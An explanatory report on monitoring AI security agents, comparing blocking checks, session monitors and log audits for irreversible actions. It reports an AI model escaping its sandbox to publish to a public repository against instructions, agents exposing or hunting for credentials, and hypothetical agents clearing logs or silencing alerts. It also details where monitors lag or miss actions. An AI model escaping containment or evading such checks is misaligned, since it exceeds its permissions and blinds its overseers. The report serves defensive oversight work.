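# Blocking versus after-the-fact monitoring of fast, irreversible actions by AI security agents

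## What security agents do and when a monitor can act

A security agent is an AI model that uses tools to do security work, such as investigating alerts, containing an attack or testing a system for weaknesses. It works through tool calls, each a request to run a command or use a service. Most requests only look something up. Others delete a file, disable an account or switch off protective software, and the receiving computer usually carries them out within seconds. An organisation that runs such an agent can check a request before it executes, but this causes delay and blocks some legitimate work. It can also review the record afterwards and repair the damage, if repair is still possible. The choice matters most for irreversible actions, whose consequences nobody can undo in practice, even if the setting or file itself can be restored.

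### The work and the permissions it needs

Most security agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Vendors now sell agents for every stage, from sorting alerts to acting on them, as Elastic's *Why 2026 is the Year to Upgrade to an Agentic AI SOC* describes. The volume of alerts explains the demand. Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, cite surveys that put a large company's SOC above 100,000 alerts a day, with nearly 70% never investigated further. Almost all alerts are harmless, but somebody still has to decide whether to close each one or pass it to a more senior analyst, a step known as tier-1 triage.

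Agents that triage alerts need little access. The prototype agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) has read-only access, and a governance layer logs every decision it makes. Microsoft gives its Security Alert Triage Agent slightly more access. For alerts about user accounts, the agent needs permission to read basic security data, read from Microsoft's Security Copilot and manage alerts. It resolves alerts that it classifies as false alarms, but if it classifies an alert as real, the incident stays open for an analyst.

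Microsoft says in its FAQs for six preview agents that none of them takes an action that can't be undone, and it gives an alert's status as an example of something easy to reverse. The status can be changed back, but a closed alert may never get a second look while the attack behind it continues. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The best dismissed 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. The paper's own design dismissed 3.1%, but it sent more alerts to human analysts (18.4%, against 8.5% to 14.0% for the other five). Nearly all the attack alerts came from someone scanning a web server, so the percentages are weak evidence about attacks that use stolen passwords. The results still show that an agent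 with almost no power to change anything can let an attack through.

A security agent needs real power to contain an attack, meaning to stop it from spreading. Since 2023, Microsoft has sold automatic attack disruption, which isolates machines, disables compromised accounts and blocks hostile internet addresses. According to Help Net Security's *Pondurance MDR Essentials uses autonomous SOC to tackle AI-driven attacks* (2026), the security firm Pondurance lets its agent end a user's sessions, revoke access tokens and suspend the account until an analyst has looked at it. Vendors promote these products on speed. Blackpoint Cyber claims to contain attacks on accounts in under two minutes on average and in 21 seconds at best, according to Help Net Security's *Blackpoint AI SOC Agent autonomously contains identity-based attacks* (2026). These are the vendor's own figures, but new guidance from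 the US government's cybersecurity agency also calls for faster containment, as Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Waiting five minutes for a person to answer an approval request would more than triple Blackpoint's average containment time.

Some permissions cover more than accounts. Microsoft's list for its Defender products includes advanced live response, which opens a remote command line on a machine, and detection tuning, which changes what raises an alert. An agent with a remote command line and administrator rights on a server could clear that server's event log, and one that can tune detections could silence the alert that would have exposed its mistake.

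An agent's permissions depend partly on whose identity it uses. Microsoft lets customers create a dedicated identity for an agent, with permissions chosen for the job, or run the agent on an existing user's credentials, which gives it all of that user's permissions. Using a person's credentials also makes logs harder to interpret, since an entry may show the user's name whether the user or the agent acted. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, reported in its survey release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity.

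Some security agents attack on purpose. Penetration testing means breaking into a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses before a criminal does, and Tsegai and colleagues list it among the jobs that researchers have tried to give to language models. A list of permissions describes these agents poorly, because every successful break-in gives the agent access that no administrator granted, and a command that is allowed against one server can be an intrusion against another. The limit on a testing agent is its scope, the list of systems that the owner has agreed to expose. A monitor that doesn't have this list can't distinguish authorized actions from unauthorized ones.

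### One action, from proposal to answer

Suppose a company's security agent is handling suspected credential theft on a file server. In the middle of the night, an accounting department user account has started reading thousands of files, using a machine it has never used before. The agent searches the sign-in records, looks up what else the account can reach, ends its sessions and resets its password. Across all the alerts it handles that day, the agent makes 2,000 tool calls, of which 1,700 only read data and 300 change something. These numbers and the times below are illustrative.

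Roy and Singh describe a similar case in which an intruder uses a finance analyst's stolen password and moves towards a database server. Their prototype scores each possible response as 0.7 times its containment value minus 0.3 times its business impact. Isolating the analyst's workstation scores 0.599 and disabling the account scores 0.498, so the prototype ranks isolation first. One incident on a synthetic network of 50 nodes is weak evidence that the ranking is good. The speed is more informative, because the prototype went from alert to proposed response in about half a second, while an analyst usually takes several minutes to do the same work.

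Suppose the agent on the file server finds the folder where the accounts department keeps its month-end work. The folder has no backup, and it looks like the thief's collection of stolen files.

| Time | Stage | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | Proposed | The agent makes a tool call to delete the folder |
| 02:14:06 | Approved | The agent's permissions cover the deletion and nothing else stands in the way |
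| 02:14:07 | Executed | The server deletes the folder |
| 02:14:08 | Logged | An entry with the account, the command and the time reaches the log store |
| 09:30 | Detected | An accountant asks where the folder went, and an analyst finds the entry |
| 09:50 | Answered | The analyst suspends the agent's access |

The detection delay is the time from when an action is executed until a person or system recognises it as harmful, here 7 hours and 16 minutes. The response delay is the time from that recognition until the agent stops or loses its access, here 20 minutes. The agent keeps working during both delays. If it makes its 300 daily changes at an even pace, one every 4.8 minutes, it will make about 95 more by 09:50, and someone will have to review them all. A shorter response delay would have reduced that number but would not have prevented the harm to the folder.

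A blocking check prevents a proposed action from executing until it is approved. The approver may be a fixed rule (such as no deletions on file servers), a model that reads the request, or a person. At Level 1 of the Cloud Security Alliance's autonomy scale, a person must approve every action the agent takes. Roy and Singh propose sending only plans with a high projected impact on the business to an analyst and letting the rest proceed automatically. Permissions can also block actions, but more crudely, because they determine in advance which calls can succeed, regardless of the circumstances of each call.

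A session monitor reads the session while it runs and can pause it, but it doesn't approve each action first. OpenAI has built one for its own long-running models. What the monitor can protect depends on when it detects a problem. If it had detected the agent's plan at 02:13, the folder would have survived. By 02:14:10, it could only have protected whatever the agent was going to touch next. A session monitor also has more context than a check on single requests. Looking up the backup schedule, pausing a backup job and deleting an old copy may each have an innocent explanation, but all three in a row are worth questioning.

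An after-the-fact audit reviews logs or session records once an action has executed. It doesn't delay the action, and the reviewer has the benefit of hindsight, but it depends on the records existing. Tsegai and colleagues found that when an agent's searches returned no records, four of their five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, as though an empty result were evidence that no attack had occurred. They studied alert triage, not audits of other agents, but a model that audits logs could easily make the same mistake and conclude that nothing happened when an agent had wiped the log.

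Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses "real-time failure detection" for automated monitoring that can halt an agent or call in a person. The term covers both session monitors and some blocking checks. The difference between them is crucial when an action is irreversible, so it is worth asking whether a product sold as real-time makes the action wait for the check.

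Monitors make two kinds of error. A false block is a legitimate action that the blocking check refuses, and a miss is a harmful action that the monitor lets through. The corresponding rates are:

- false-block rate = legitimate actions refused ÷ all legitimate actions
- miss rate = harmful actions let through ÷ all harmful actions

A monitor's false-block rate is measured over legitimate actions and its miss rate over harmful ones, which should be far fewer. On a day when everything the agent does is legitimate, a check with a 1% false-block rate refuses three of the 300 changes, or 20 calls if it also covers the 1,700 that only read. An organisation will therefore learn its false-block rate within weeks, if only from complaints. Months of ordinary use may include too few harmful actions to show what share the monitor would miss.

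### Why testing beforehand does not settle it

Testing an agent before deployment helps, but it does not replace monitoring, because tests cover only the situations the testers thought of, and only for as long as the tests run. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured, and the company paused access to it. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, an internal chat service. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to cut it off from outside systems, and then submitted its work to a public code repository. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already seen the method and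 used it.

This was a research model rather than a security agent, and OpenAI doesn't report how often such things happened, but the same mechanism applies to security agents. A twenty-minute test would have shown the model respecting its sandbox. A security agent that works through the night on a difficult incident has the same opportunity to keep trying, and it starts with more access.

### What organisations do now

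The most direct figures on current practice come from an online survey that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran in January 2026, with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Asked what happens when an AI agent exceeds its scope, 11% said their organisation blocks the action automatically, 38% said the action requires a person's approval, and 24% said it must be logged. So about half use a blocking check, usually human approval, and about a quarter rely on an audit.

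These figures cover AI agents of every kind, most of which do nothing as urgent as containing an attack. They are based on what respondents say their rules are, which is weaker evidence than a log of what the rules stopped. Token Security, which sells controls for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Rules can only apply to agents that somebody knows about, and 82% of the organisations had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year.

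The same survey suggests that people who rely on the record often read it late. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that monitoring was periodic at 59% of organisations, and Simko's *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (2026), written for Token Security, reports that 16% had continuous real-time monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that many organisations let agents work within set limits and step in when the risk rises, rather than trying to stop every action as it happens. Just over half of respondents (53%) run agents autonomously for low-risk tasks and keep human review for higher-risk actions.

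This arrangement is sensible if actions are sorted correctly by risk. On the file server, it would let the 1,700 lookups through and hold some of the 300 changes. It would hold the deletion of the accounts department's folder only if deletion was on the high-risk list.

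## Sorting the agent's actions by what can be undone

A high-risk list built from the names of commands would contain mistakes in both directions. Deleting a folder does little harm if last night's backup holds a copy. Uploading a file changes nothing on the company's own systems, yet the harm may be permanent. To sort an action properly, someone has to ask what the company could get back afterwards:

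1. Can anyone restore the state that the action changed, meaning the file, setting, account or connection?
2. Can anyone undo the consequence, meaning whatever happened because the state changed?
3. How soon after execution does the harm become final?

The accounts department's folder had no backup, so nobody can restore the files. The staff might rebuild the month-end work from invoices and bank statements, but that would take days. The harm was final at 02:14:07, when the server deleted the folder. The password reset in the same incident was much less serious, because the help desk can issue a new password and the user loses a morning's work at most.

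Some harm becomes final at a known deadline, such as the day a cloud provider empties its recycle bin, and an audit that finishes before then can still prevent it. Other harm becomes final when an outsider does something, such as reading a published file. The company can't predict when that will happen and may never learn when it did.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a simpler sorting, in which a SOC agent labels every action as reversible or irreversible. The agent can quarantine an email or end a session by itself, but it needs a person's approval to wipe data or destroy a credential. It must also write a rollback script, a set of commands that reverses the action, for everything it proposes. Writing the script is a good way to find out whether anyone can restore the earlier state, but it reveals little about the action's consequences, because a script can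 successfully close a firewall port after an intruder has already come through. The paper's experiments measured speed and detection accuracy, so they don't show how often the scripts work.

### Evidence

After an attack, a company has to work out what the intruder did and where else to look. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the US standards institute's current guidance, warns that a superficial search can make an incident look smaller than it is and let it continue unnoticed on other machines. An agent that destroys the traces on one machine can therefore prolong the attack on others. NIST also treats incident data as evidence even when nobody expects a prosecution, as is usual with malware.

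Some evidence disappears much faster than the rest. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, better known as RFC 3227, tell investigators to collect the shortest-lived evidence first. They give this order of volatility for a typical system:

1. registers and cache, the small stores inside the processor
2. memory, the list of running programs, and the tables that show which other machines this one communicates with
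3. temporary file systems
4. the disk
5. remote logging and monitoring data
6. the physical configuration and the layout of the network
7. archival media

The list is more than twenty years old and was written with a single computer in mind. The security vendor Vectra AI still uses it as the reference. Its *Digital forensics, from evidence handling to admissibility* puts the temporary files of containers (small, disposable environments that run one program) in the third tier.

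A security agent may have good reason to take several actions that destroy evidence near the top of this list. It might reboot a machine to finish installing a patch, which wipes the memory, the list of running programs and often the temporary files. Some malware never writes itself to disk, so a reboot can remove the only copy. Reimaging, a standard way to remove an infection, overwrites the disk with a clean copy of the operating system and destroys the evidence on it. Deleting a cloud server also destroys its disk unless the provider keeps it. In each case the evidence is lost once the action runs, and only a copy made beforehand helps. Brezinski and Killalea advise against shutting a machine down before evidence collection is complete, partly because the attacker may have altered the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence.

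They also observed that reinstalling a system had become the "easy option" while archiving the evidence was still hard. Agents widen this gap because they can reimage a server with a single tool call, whereas copying a large server's memory takes minutes and requires storage. A company may reasonably decide to wipe an infected laptop without copying anything, since it would learn little from the evidence. It should make that decision in advance and for specific kinds of machine, because an agent can't predict during an incident which machine will turn out to matter.

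Even a lookup can damage evidence if the agent runs it on the affected machine. Brezinski and Killalea warn against programs that change the access time of every file, and an agent that searches a whole disk may do this on a system that records access times. The investigator then can't tell which files the intruder opened. Searching a central log store doesn't change access times on the affected machine.

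Logs need separate treatment because an agent can damage them in two ways, by clearing them or by disabling them. MITRE, a US non-profit, lists clearing and disabling Windows event logs as separate techniques in *Defense Impairment*, part of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacker techniques. Cleared entries may survive elsewhere. NIST recommends constantly transferring log data to a small number of log servers, and if a company does this, clearing the log on one machine destroys only the entries not yet transferred. If the agent turns logging off, entries for the next few hours are never created, so no backup can contain them. The agent can turn logging back on in a second, but this doesn't recover the missing entries.

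MITRE describes log clearing as something attackers do, but an agent that clears a log to free disk space does the same damage. Later audits depend on the log, so clearing it belongs higher on the list than the value of its entries alone would suggest.

ATT&CK's names are useful for sorting the agent's actions because many detection products already label commands with them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the April release split Defense Evasion into two categories, Stealth and Defense Impairment, so a company that matches its agent's actions to older detection rules should check which ATT&CK version the rules follow.

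### Data that leaves the company

Sending a file outside the company leaves the original where it was, so there is nothing to restore. The harm comes from other people having a copy, which the sender usually can't get back.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check on the actions of the company's coding agent. In an example adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, the agent prepared a command to share a script for debugging by posting it as a Gist, a page on the code-hosting site GitHub. The check blocks this because the user may consider the script confidential. By default, it treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, and the customer has to name any other trusted destinations. A security agent needs a similar list, because the command to send a log file to a company's incident-response contractor may differ by only one word from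 the command to send it to a public website.

Public scanning services pose a particular risk for security agents. They identify malware quickly by running a suspicious file through dozens of antivirus programs and reporting the results, but they also commonly share the file with security firms and paying subscribers. Suppose the agent on the file server uploads a spreadsheet because it contains a suspicious macro. If the spreadsheet is last month's payroll, those firms and subscribers can now download everyone's salary. The upload can also warn the intruder, who may be watching the service for his own files. The agent could instead have sent the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the contents, to learn whether anyone had seen the file before without revealing what was in it.

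A request that looks like a lookup can also leak data. Anthropic tested its check on artificial attempts to leak data, some of which put a password or key inside a web address. Fetching that address sends the secret to whoever runs the site. A rule that allows all read-only requests would need an exception for requests that go outside the company.

The OpenAI research model that escaped its sandbox shows how quickly a publication becomes final. The model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. It then followed the benchmark's instructions to submit a pull request on GitHub, a public proposal to change shared code, instead of keeping to Slack.

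OpenAI soon closed the pull request, but six successive record submissions, from 3,030 training steps down to 2,890, cite it. Another AI model, Anthropic's Opus 4.7, made one of those submissions after seeing the pull request during an evaluation by the company Prime Intellect and building on its method.

Closing the pull request dealt with the repository, but it could not undo the disclosure to people who had already read the method. The harm was final once the first person read it, and OpenAI doesn't report how long that took. Little was at stake, since OpenAI lost only control over when to publish, and the benchmark gained a better method. A penetration-testing agent could make the same mistake by publishing a description of a weakness that its client has not yet fixed, and criminals might read it.

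### Credentials

Containing an attack often means taking away credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove who someone is. How much disruption this causes depends heavily on what else relied on them.

Revoking a session token makes a user sign in again. Resetting a password locks the user out until the new one arrives, which is more disruptive for an accountant at nine in the morning on the last day of the month than at two in the morning. Revoking a key that a program uses is harder to undo. If the agent revokes the key that the payroll system uses to reach the bank, payroll stops until someone installs a new key everywhere the old one was used, and the company may not have a complete list of those places. The company can eventually restore the service, but if it misses a payment deadline in the meantime, it can't undo that.

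Deleting a credential is harder to undo than disabling it. If the agent deletes an account on a Windows network, a new account with the same name gets a different internal identifier, so it doesn't inherit the old account's permissions. The extreme case is deleting the only copy of an encryption key, which immediately makes every file encrypted with it unreadable, including any backups that use the same key. Cloud providers therefore usually make customers wait before such a deletion takes effect.

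An agent can also expose a credential. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Revoking the token would prevent further use, but anyone who had already used it would keep whatever they had copied. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit a sign-in error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Each request only reads a file, but the tokens may end up in the session record, where everyone with access can see them.

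Lockouts need special care because they can shut out the people who could reverse them. If the agent decides that an intruder controls the administrators' accounts and disables them all, no administrator is left to re-enable them, even though doing so would take only a moment. A faulty sign-in policy can likewise lock out a whole company, including its administrators. Vallabhaneni and colleagues warn that accidental lockouts can take hours of manual work to undo, and during that time nobody can respond to the attack either. Disabling one of the last accounts that could reverse a lockout should therefore count as a different action from disabling an ordinary account.

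### Defences

Sometimes a security agent has to weaken the company's protection. Endpoint protection, the software that watches a machine for malicious programs, can crash a server or block a legitimate update. The usual remedies are to stop the software temporarily or add an exclusion, which tells it to ignore a certain folder or file type. Opening a firewall port may be the only way to bring a blocked service back. Restoring any of these settings takes seconds, but it doesn't remove whatever entered in the meantime.

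Attackers want the same gaps in protection. MITRE's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026) lists more than a hundred attack groups, campaigns and malicious programs that have interfered with security software. One of them, Raspberry Robin, adds an exclusion covering the entire main drive. An agent trying to silence a false alarm could easily write an exclusion nearly as broad.

An exclusion is also easy to miss, because the protection software keeps running and the machine appears healthy. If the agent stops the software altogether, the machine disappears from the central console, and somebody may notice. MITRE recommends regularly checking that every expected machine still reports to the console and, separately, that no unexpected exclusions have appeared.

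The harm from a lowered defence builds up over time, unlike the harm from a deletion. Suppose that attempts which the protection would have stopped reach a machine at an average of *r* per hour, independently of one another, and that each succeeds if the protection is off. The chance that at least one gets in during *t* hours is:

1 − e^(−rt)

If attempts come once every ten hours on average, the chance of one occurring during five minutes without protection is about 0.8%. It rises to about 53% if the protection stays off for 7 hours and 36 minutes, the combined detection and response delay for the deleted folder. The rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which fails during an attack, when an intruder already inside the network may be trying the same entry point every minute. The calculation still shows that an early audit can prevent most of the harm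 from a lowered defence, but it can't prevent any of the harm from a deletion without a backup.

After restoring the setting, someone also has to search the machine for anything that arrived while the protection was off. If logging was also off, the search may never be conclusive, and the safe course is to rebuild the machine.

### Isolating a machine or ending a session

Isolation cuts a machine's network connections, usually all except its link to the security console, and an analyst can reconnect it with a click. A user whose session the agent has ended can sign in again. Both actions are easier to reverse than a disk wipe, which is why vendors are willing to automate them. NIST suggests that organisations consider automatic containment, such as moving a compromised machine to an isolated network.

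Vallabhaneni and colleagues classify disconnecting a machine as an irreversible action that needs a person's approval. The connection is easy to restore, but users can't get back the time they lost while the machine was offline. Their classification makes more sense for a server that other machines depend on than for a receptionist's laptop. Their example is an agent that quarantines the only DNS server, which translates names into network addresses, so the other machines can no longer find one another.

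*Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (Cai, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in a test for security agents based on the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel company. An agent has to justify each containment action by its effects on data security, availability and business operations. In the sample answer, the agent isolates two workstations because they are not critical. It keeps a server connected so that its service can continue, and blocks only certain traffic from it to a hostile network. A correct set of containment actions earns 20 points and a wrong or missing set loses 20, but at some stages the right answer may be to do nothing. The test is still a design, with no results for any agent.

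Isolation can also destroy evidence. Brezinski and Killalea warn that an attacker may have installed a "deadman switch", a program that wipes the traces when the machine loses its connection. NIST's examples of automatic containment include halting an infected container, which ends the programs in its memory. If the platform then replaces the container with a fresh one, as many do, the temporary files disappear too. An agent that follows the order of volatility would copy the memory first, but the attack would continue meanwhile.

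That delay can also do harm. NIST calls it dangerous to delay containment in order to watch an attacker, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. The same risk exists while an isolation request sits in an approval queue. On the file server, the thief can keep copying files while the agent waits, and the company can't get those copies back. Taking an ordinary laptop offline for ten minutes usually does less harm than allowing ten more minutes of theft, but the opposite could easily be true for a server that runs a hospital's admissions or a factory's controls.

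Isolation also needs an end time, because an isolation that is harmless at night can cause an outage when the working day starts. NIST suggests deciding how long a containment measure should last, and gives a few hours, two weeks and permanently as examples.

### How the same command changes class

A list of actions is only a first sorting, because the answers depend on facts that the command doesn't contain.

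If a folder has been backed up, its deletion can be undone, except for changes made since the backup ran. For month-end accounts, a copy from 11 p.m. is nearly as good as the original, while one from the previous month is nearly worthless. NIST also advises checking a backup for corruption and signs of compromise before restoring from it, so an untested backup is weak grounds for calling a deletion reversible. A backup also offers little protection against an agent that has permission to delete it.

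Retention settings, which determine how long a system keeps deleted or old data, also affect what can be undone. If a mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, users have 30 days to recover them. An agent that shortens the period to one day destroys nothing that anyone is using, but it leaves only a day to reverse each later deletion. Changes to retention, backups and logging therefore belong in the same category as the actions they would make irreversible.

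The scope of an action is the easiest fact to get wrong. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", where a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. The user may have meant the branches on their own computer, but the agent found the ones on the shared server and tried to delete every branch that matched a pattern. Anthropic also describes honest mistakes in which an agent treats a shared resource as if it existed only for testing. A penetration tester's agent constantly faces this risk, since the client's live database and its test copy may have almost identical names.

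Whether an edit is safe can depend on version control, which keeps the earlier versions of a file. Anthropic lets its agent edit files inside a project without a check because a person can review the changes in the version history. It blocks the agent from overwriting that history, without which the edits could not be undone.

What the machine is used for matters too. When commands on one of its machines kept hanging, OpenAI's long-running model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command timed out, and OpenAI judged the incident low severity. On a machine under investigation, the same command could have ended the intruder's programs before anyone recorded them.

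When an agent makes a tool call, whoever decides whether it can be undone needs to know how old the backup is, where the data is going and what else depends on the target. The agent's description is a poor source for this because the agent may have misunderstood the situation. If nobody can establish these facts in time, it is safer to treat the action as irreversible.

The following table provisionally sorts sixteen actions. It assumes ordinary settings and no copies other than those listed in the last column. The codes in brackets are ATT&CK technique numbers.

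| Action | Legitimate use | What the company loses | When the loss is final | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a Windows event log (T1685.005) | Free disk space | The record of past activity on the machine | At execution | Entries already on a log server |
| Turn off Windows event logging (T1685.001) | Reduce the load on a busy server | The record of everything until logging resumes | As each event passes unrecorded | Nothing, though other logs may show part of it |
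| Reboot a machine | Finish installing a patch | Memory, running programs and open connections | At execution | A copy of the memory made beforehand |
| Reimage a machine or delete a cloud server (T1578.003) | Remove an infection | The disk as well as the memory | At execution, unless a provider keeps the disk | Copies of the disk and memory made beforehand |
| Delete a folder | Remove malware or a thief's collection of files | The files | At execution, or when the last retained copy expires | A recent, tested backup |
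| Send an internal file outside or publish it | Share evidence with a contractor | Control over who has the contents | When the first unauthorised person reads it | Nothing, though taking it down limits further copying |
| Upload a sample to a public scanning service | Identify malware | Confidentiality, and perhaps the secrecy of the investigation | When the service shares the file or someone downloads it | Nothing, though removal limits further copying |
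| Reset a user's password | Shut out a thief | The user's access for a while | The access is recoverable, but the lost working time is not | A new password from the help desk |
| Revoke a program's key | Stop the use of a stolen key | Every service that relies on the key | When a service misses a deadline | A new key, installed everywhere the old one was |
| Delete an encryption key | Retire an old key | All data encrypted with it | When the last copy of the key is gone | A copy of the key, or cancellation during a waiting period |
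| Copy a password or token into a log or ticket | Pass it to another tool | Sole control of the account | When someone else uses it | Revocation, which stops only further use |
| Stop endpoint protection (T1685) | Fix a crash or a failed update | Protection for as long as it is off | When something harmful runs | Restart it, then search or rebuild the machine |
| Add an exclusion (T1685) | Silence a false alarm | Scanning of the excluded files | When malware runs from an excluded place | Remove the exclusion and scan again |
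| Open a firewall port (T1686) | Bring back a blocked service | A barrier against outside connections | When an intruder gets through | Close the port, then look for the intruder |
| Isolate a machine | Stop an attack from spreading | The machine's service, and evidence if a deadman switch runs | Minute by minute for the service, at once for the evidence | Reconnection, and copies of the evidence made beforehand |
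| End a login session | Remove an intruder | Unsaved work | At execution | Signing in again restores access, but not the unsaved work |

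## Measuring how late an audit of the logs arrives

An after-the-fact audit can prevent harm only if somebody acts on its findings before the harm becomes irreversible. A company therefore has to know how long its audit takes from start to finish. Product descriptions rarely give that figure, because "near real time" usually refers to only one stage of the audit.

### The seven stages

Seven things have to happen between a harmful tool call and the end of the agent's access:

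1. The system that carried out the action writes a log entry.
2. The entry travels to a central store (delivery).
3. A log-analysis service processes the entry and makes it searchable (ingestion).
4. A detection rule runs and raises an alert.
5. An analyst or a model reads the alert and recognises the action as harmful (triage).
6. Somebody decides to stop the agent.
7. The agent's access ends.

The first five stages make up the detection delay, and the last two make up the response delay.

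On the file server, writing the log entry took one second. Nearly all of the 7 hours and 16 minutes passed before an accountant noticed the missing folder, because no rule flagged deletions. With a fast rule and ten minutes of triage, an analyst could have recognised the mistake at about 02:28. If suspending the agent had still taken 20 minutes, the agent would have made about seven more changes instead of 95.

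### How long the records take to arrive

CloudTrail, which records requests to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, delivers a record about five minutes after the request on average, though AWS doesn't guarantee this (*Working with CloudTrail log files*). In *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures*, a question on AWS's support forum, a customer reported waiting two to three times as long. CloudTrail sends records in batches, so some variation is normal. One customer's report doesn't show how common long waits are, but a company that plans on five minutes will sometimes wait longer.

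Microsoft 365 is much slower. Records for core services such as email, file storage and Teams typically become searchable after 60 to 90 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Search the audit log*. Other services may take longer, and Microsoft doesn't commit to a specific time. If a security agent shares a confidential document with an outsider at 02:14, an analyst who searches the log at 03:00 probably won't find the record. Practical 365, a site for Microsoft administrators, recommends using the log to reconstruct past events rather than to watch current ones.

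Microsoft once said that 95% of log records for Entra, its service for accounts and sign-ins, arrived within two minutes and 99% within five. The monitoring vendor InfraSOS still quotes these figures, but Microsoft has since removed such figures from its documentation, according to michev.info's *Microsoft 365/Azure AD audit logs and reports latency data*. Microsoft's page on Entra delays now describes the route a record takes but doesn't give a normal delay.

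According to the page, records can take about 24 hours to appear after a customer connects a new log-analysis tool, and up to three days when the customer first sends them to an Azure workspace. A company that switches on an agent and its logging at the same time may therefore have nothing to audit for the first few days. An account's last sign-in date can also take 24 hours to update, so an agent that uses this date to disable unused accounts could disable one that somebody used that morning.

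Azure Monitor, Microsoft's log-analysis service, takes less than ten seconds on average to ingest a record after receiving it. According to Microsoft's documentation for the Chinese edition of Azure, the program that collects each machine's logs uploads them every 30 seconds to two minutes. Resource logs, which cover activity inside a cloud service, usually take 3 to 10 minutes to arrive. Activity logs, which cover changes such as the deletion of a server, take 3 to 20 minutes.

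Collecting records from several providers in one place adds another delay. Secureworks' *Office 365 and Azure Data Availability* explains that the security vendor's collectors run on a schedule and query a period that ends some time before the present, to catch records that arrive late.

Published figures are enough to rule out an audit, but a company that wants to rely on one should measure its own delays. It can use the agent's account to do something harmless and recognisable, such as deleting a dummy file, and record when the log entry arrives, when the alert appears and when an analyst reads the alert. It should repeat the test at different hours, including at night. Slow cases matter more than the average, so the company should look at the maximum delay and the 95th percentile, which is the time within which 95% of tests finish.

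Timing the whole path is also better than adding up the 95th percentiles of the separate stages. The sum is usually too high because the stages rarely all run slowly at once, but it may be too low during an outage that slows all of them.

### From the record to an alert

A rule that runs every *P* minutes adds a delay of zero to *P* minutes, or *P*/2 on average. In Microsoft Sentinel, which runs detection rules on records in Azure, ordinary scheduled rules also run five minutes behind the clock to allow for late records. Near-real-time rules run every minute with a two-minute delay, according to Microsoft, so an alert normally follows two to three minutes after a record arrives. A customer can have only 50 of these rules, so it makes sense to reserve some for actions whose harm builds up over time, such as stopping endpoint protection.

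A scheduled rule can also miss a late record entirely. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* gives the example of a rule that runs every five minutes and searches for events from the last five minutes. Suppose the agent acts at 02:14 but the record arrives at 02:16. The 02:15 run happens before the record arrives, and the 02:20 run excludes it because the event is by then six minutes old, so the rule never produces an alert.

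Microsoft's remedy is to search seven minutes back and keep only the records that arrived in the last five minutes, which catches the late record without reporting others twice. Sentinel's built-in delay partly protects against short lags like this one. Catching a Microsoft 365 record that arrives 90 minutes late requires a search window longer than 90 minutes.

Triage time depends on the customer's staff, so providers' documentation is little help in estimating it. Ten minutes is a reasonable assumption for a team that is on duty around the clock and treats the alert as urgent. If a company has nobody on duty at night, triage time includes the hours until morning. In a SOC that never investigates most of its alerts, the audit may not detect the action.

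### Ending the agent's access

Suspending an agent's account often doesn't stop the agent at once. When the agent signs in, it receives an access token, a digitally signed pass that it presents with each request. The service that receives the request can verify the token's signature and expiry time without checking with the issuer that the token is still valid. This saves time, but a token can keep working after an administrator has disabled the account. Microsoft Entra's access tokens last one hour by default, so an agent that renewed its token a minute before the suspension may have 59 minutes of access left.

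Microsoft addresses this gap with continuous access evaluation. When an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its tokens, Entra notifies the service, which can then refuse a token that has not expired. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes the exchange as event-driven and says the feature became generally available in January 2022. Microsoft aims for a near-immediate response but warns that the notification can take up to 15 minutes to spread. Tokens in these sessions can last up to 28 hours, because the system no longer relies on expiry to end access.

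Few services use the feature so far. Niklas Karner of the security company ERNW inspected 740 tokens for Microsoft's own applications and found support for it in only 33, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026). Some Microsoft applications don't request tokens that support it, even from services that accept them. The tokens he inspected may not match the mix a particular company uses, but a company can check its own sign-in records, which show whether each sign-in used the feature.

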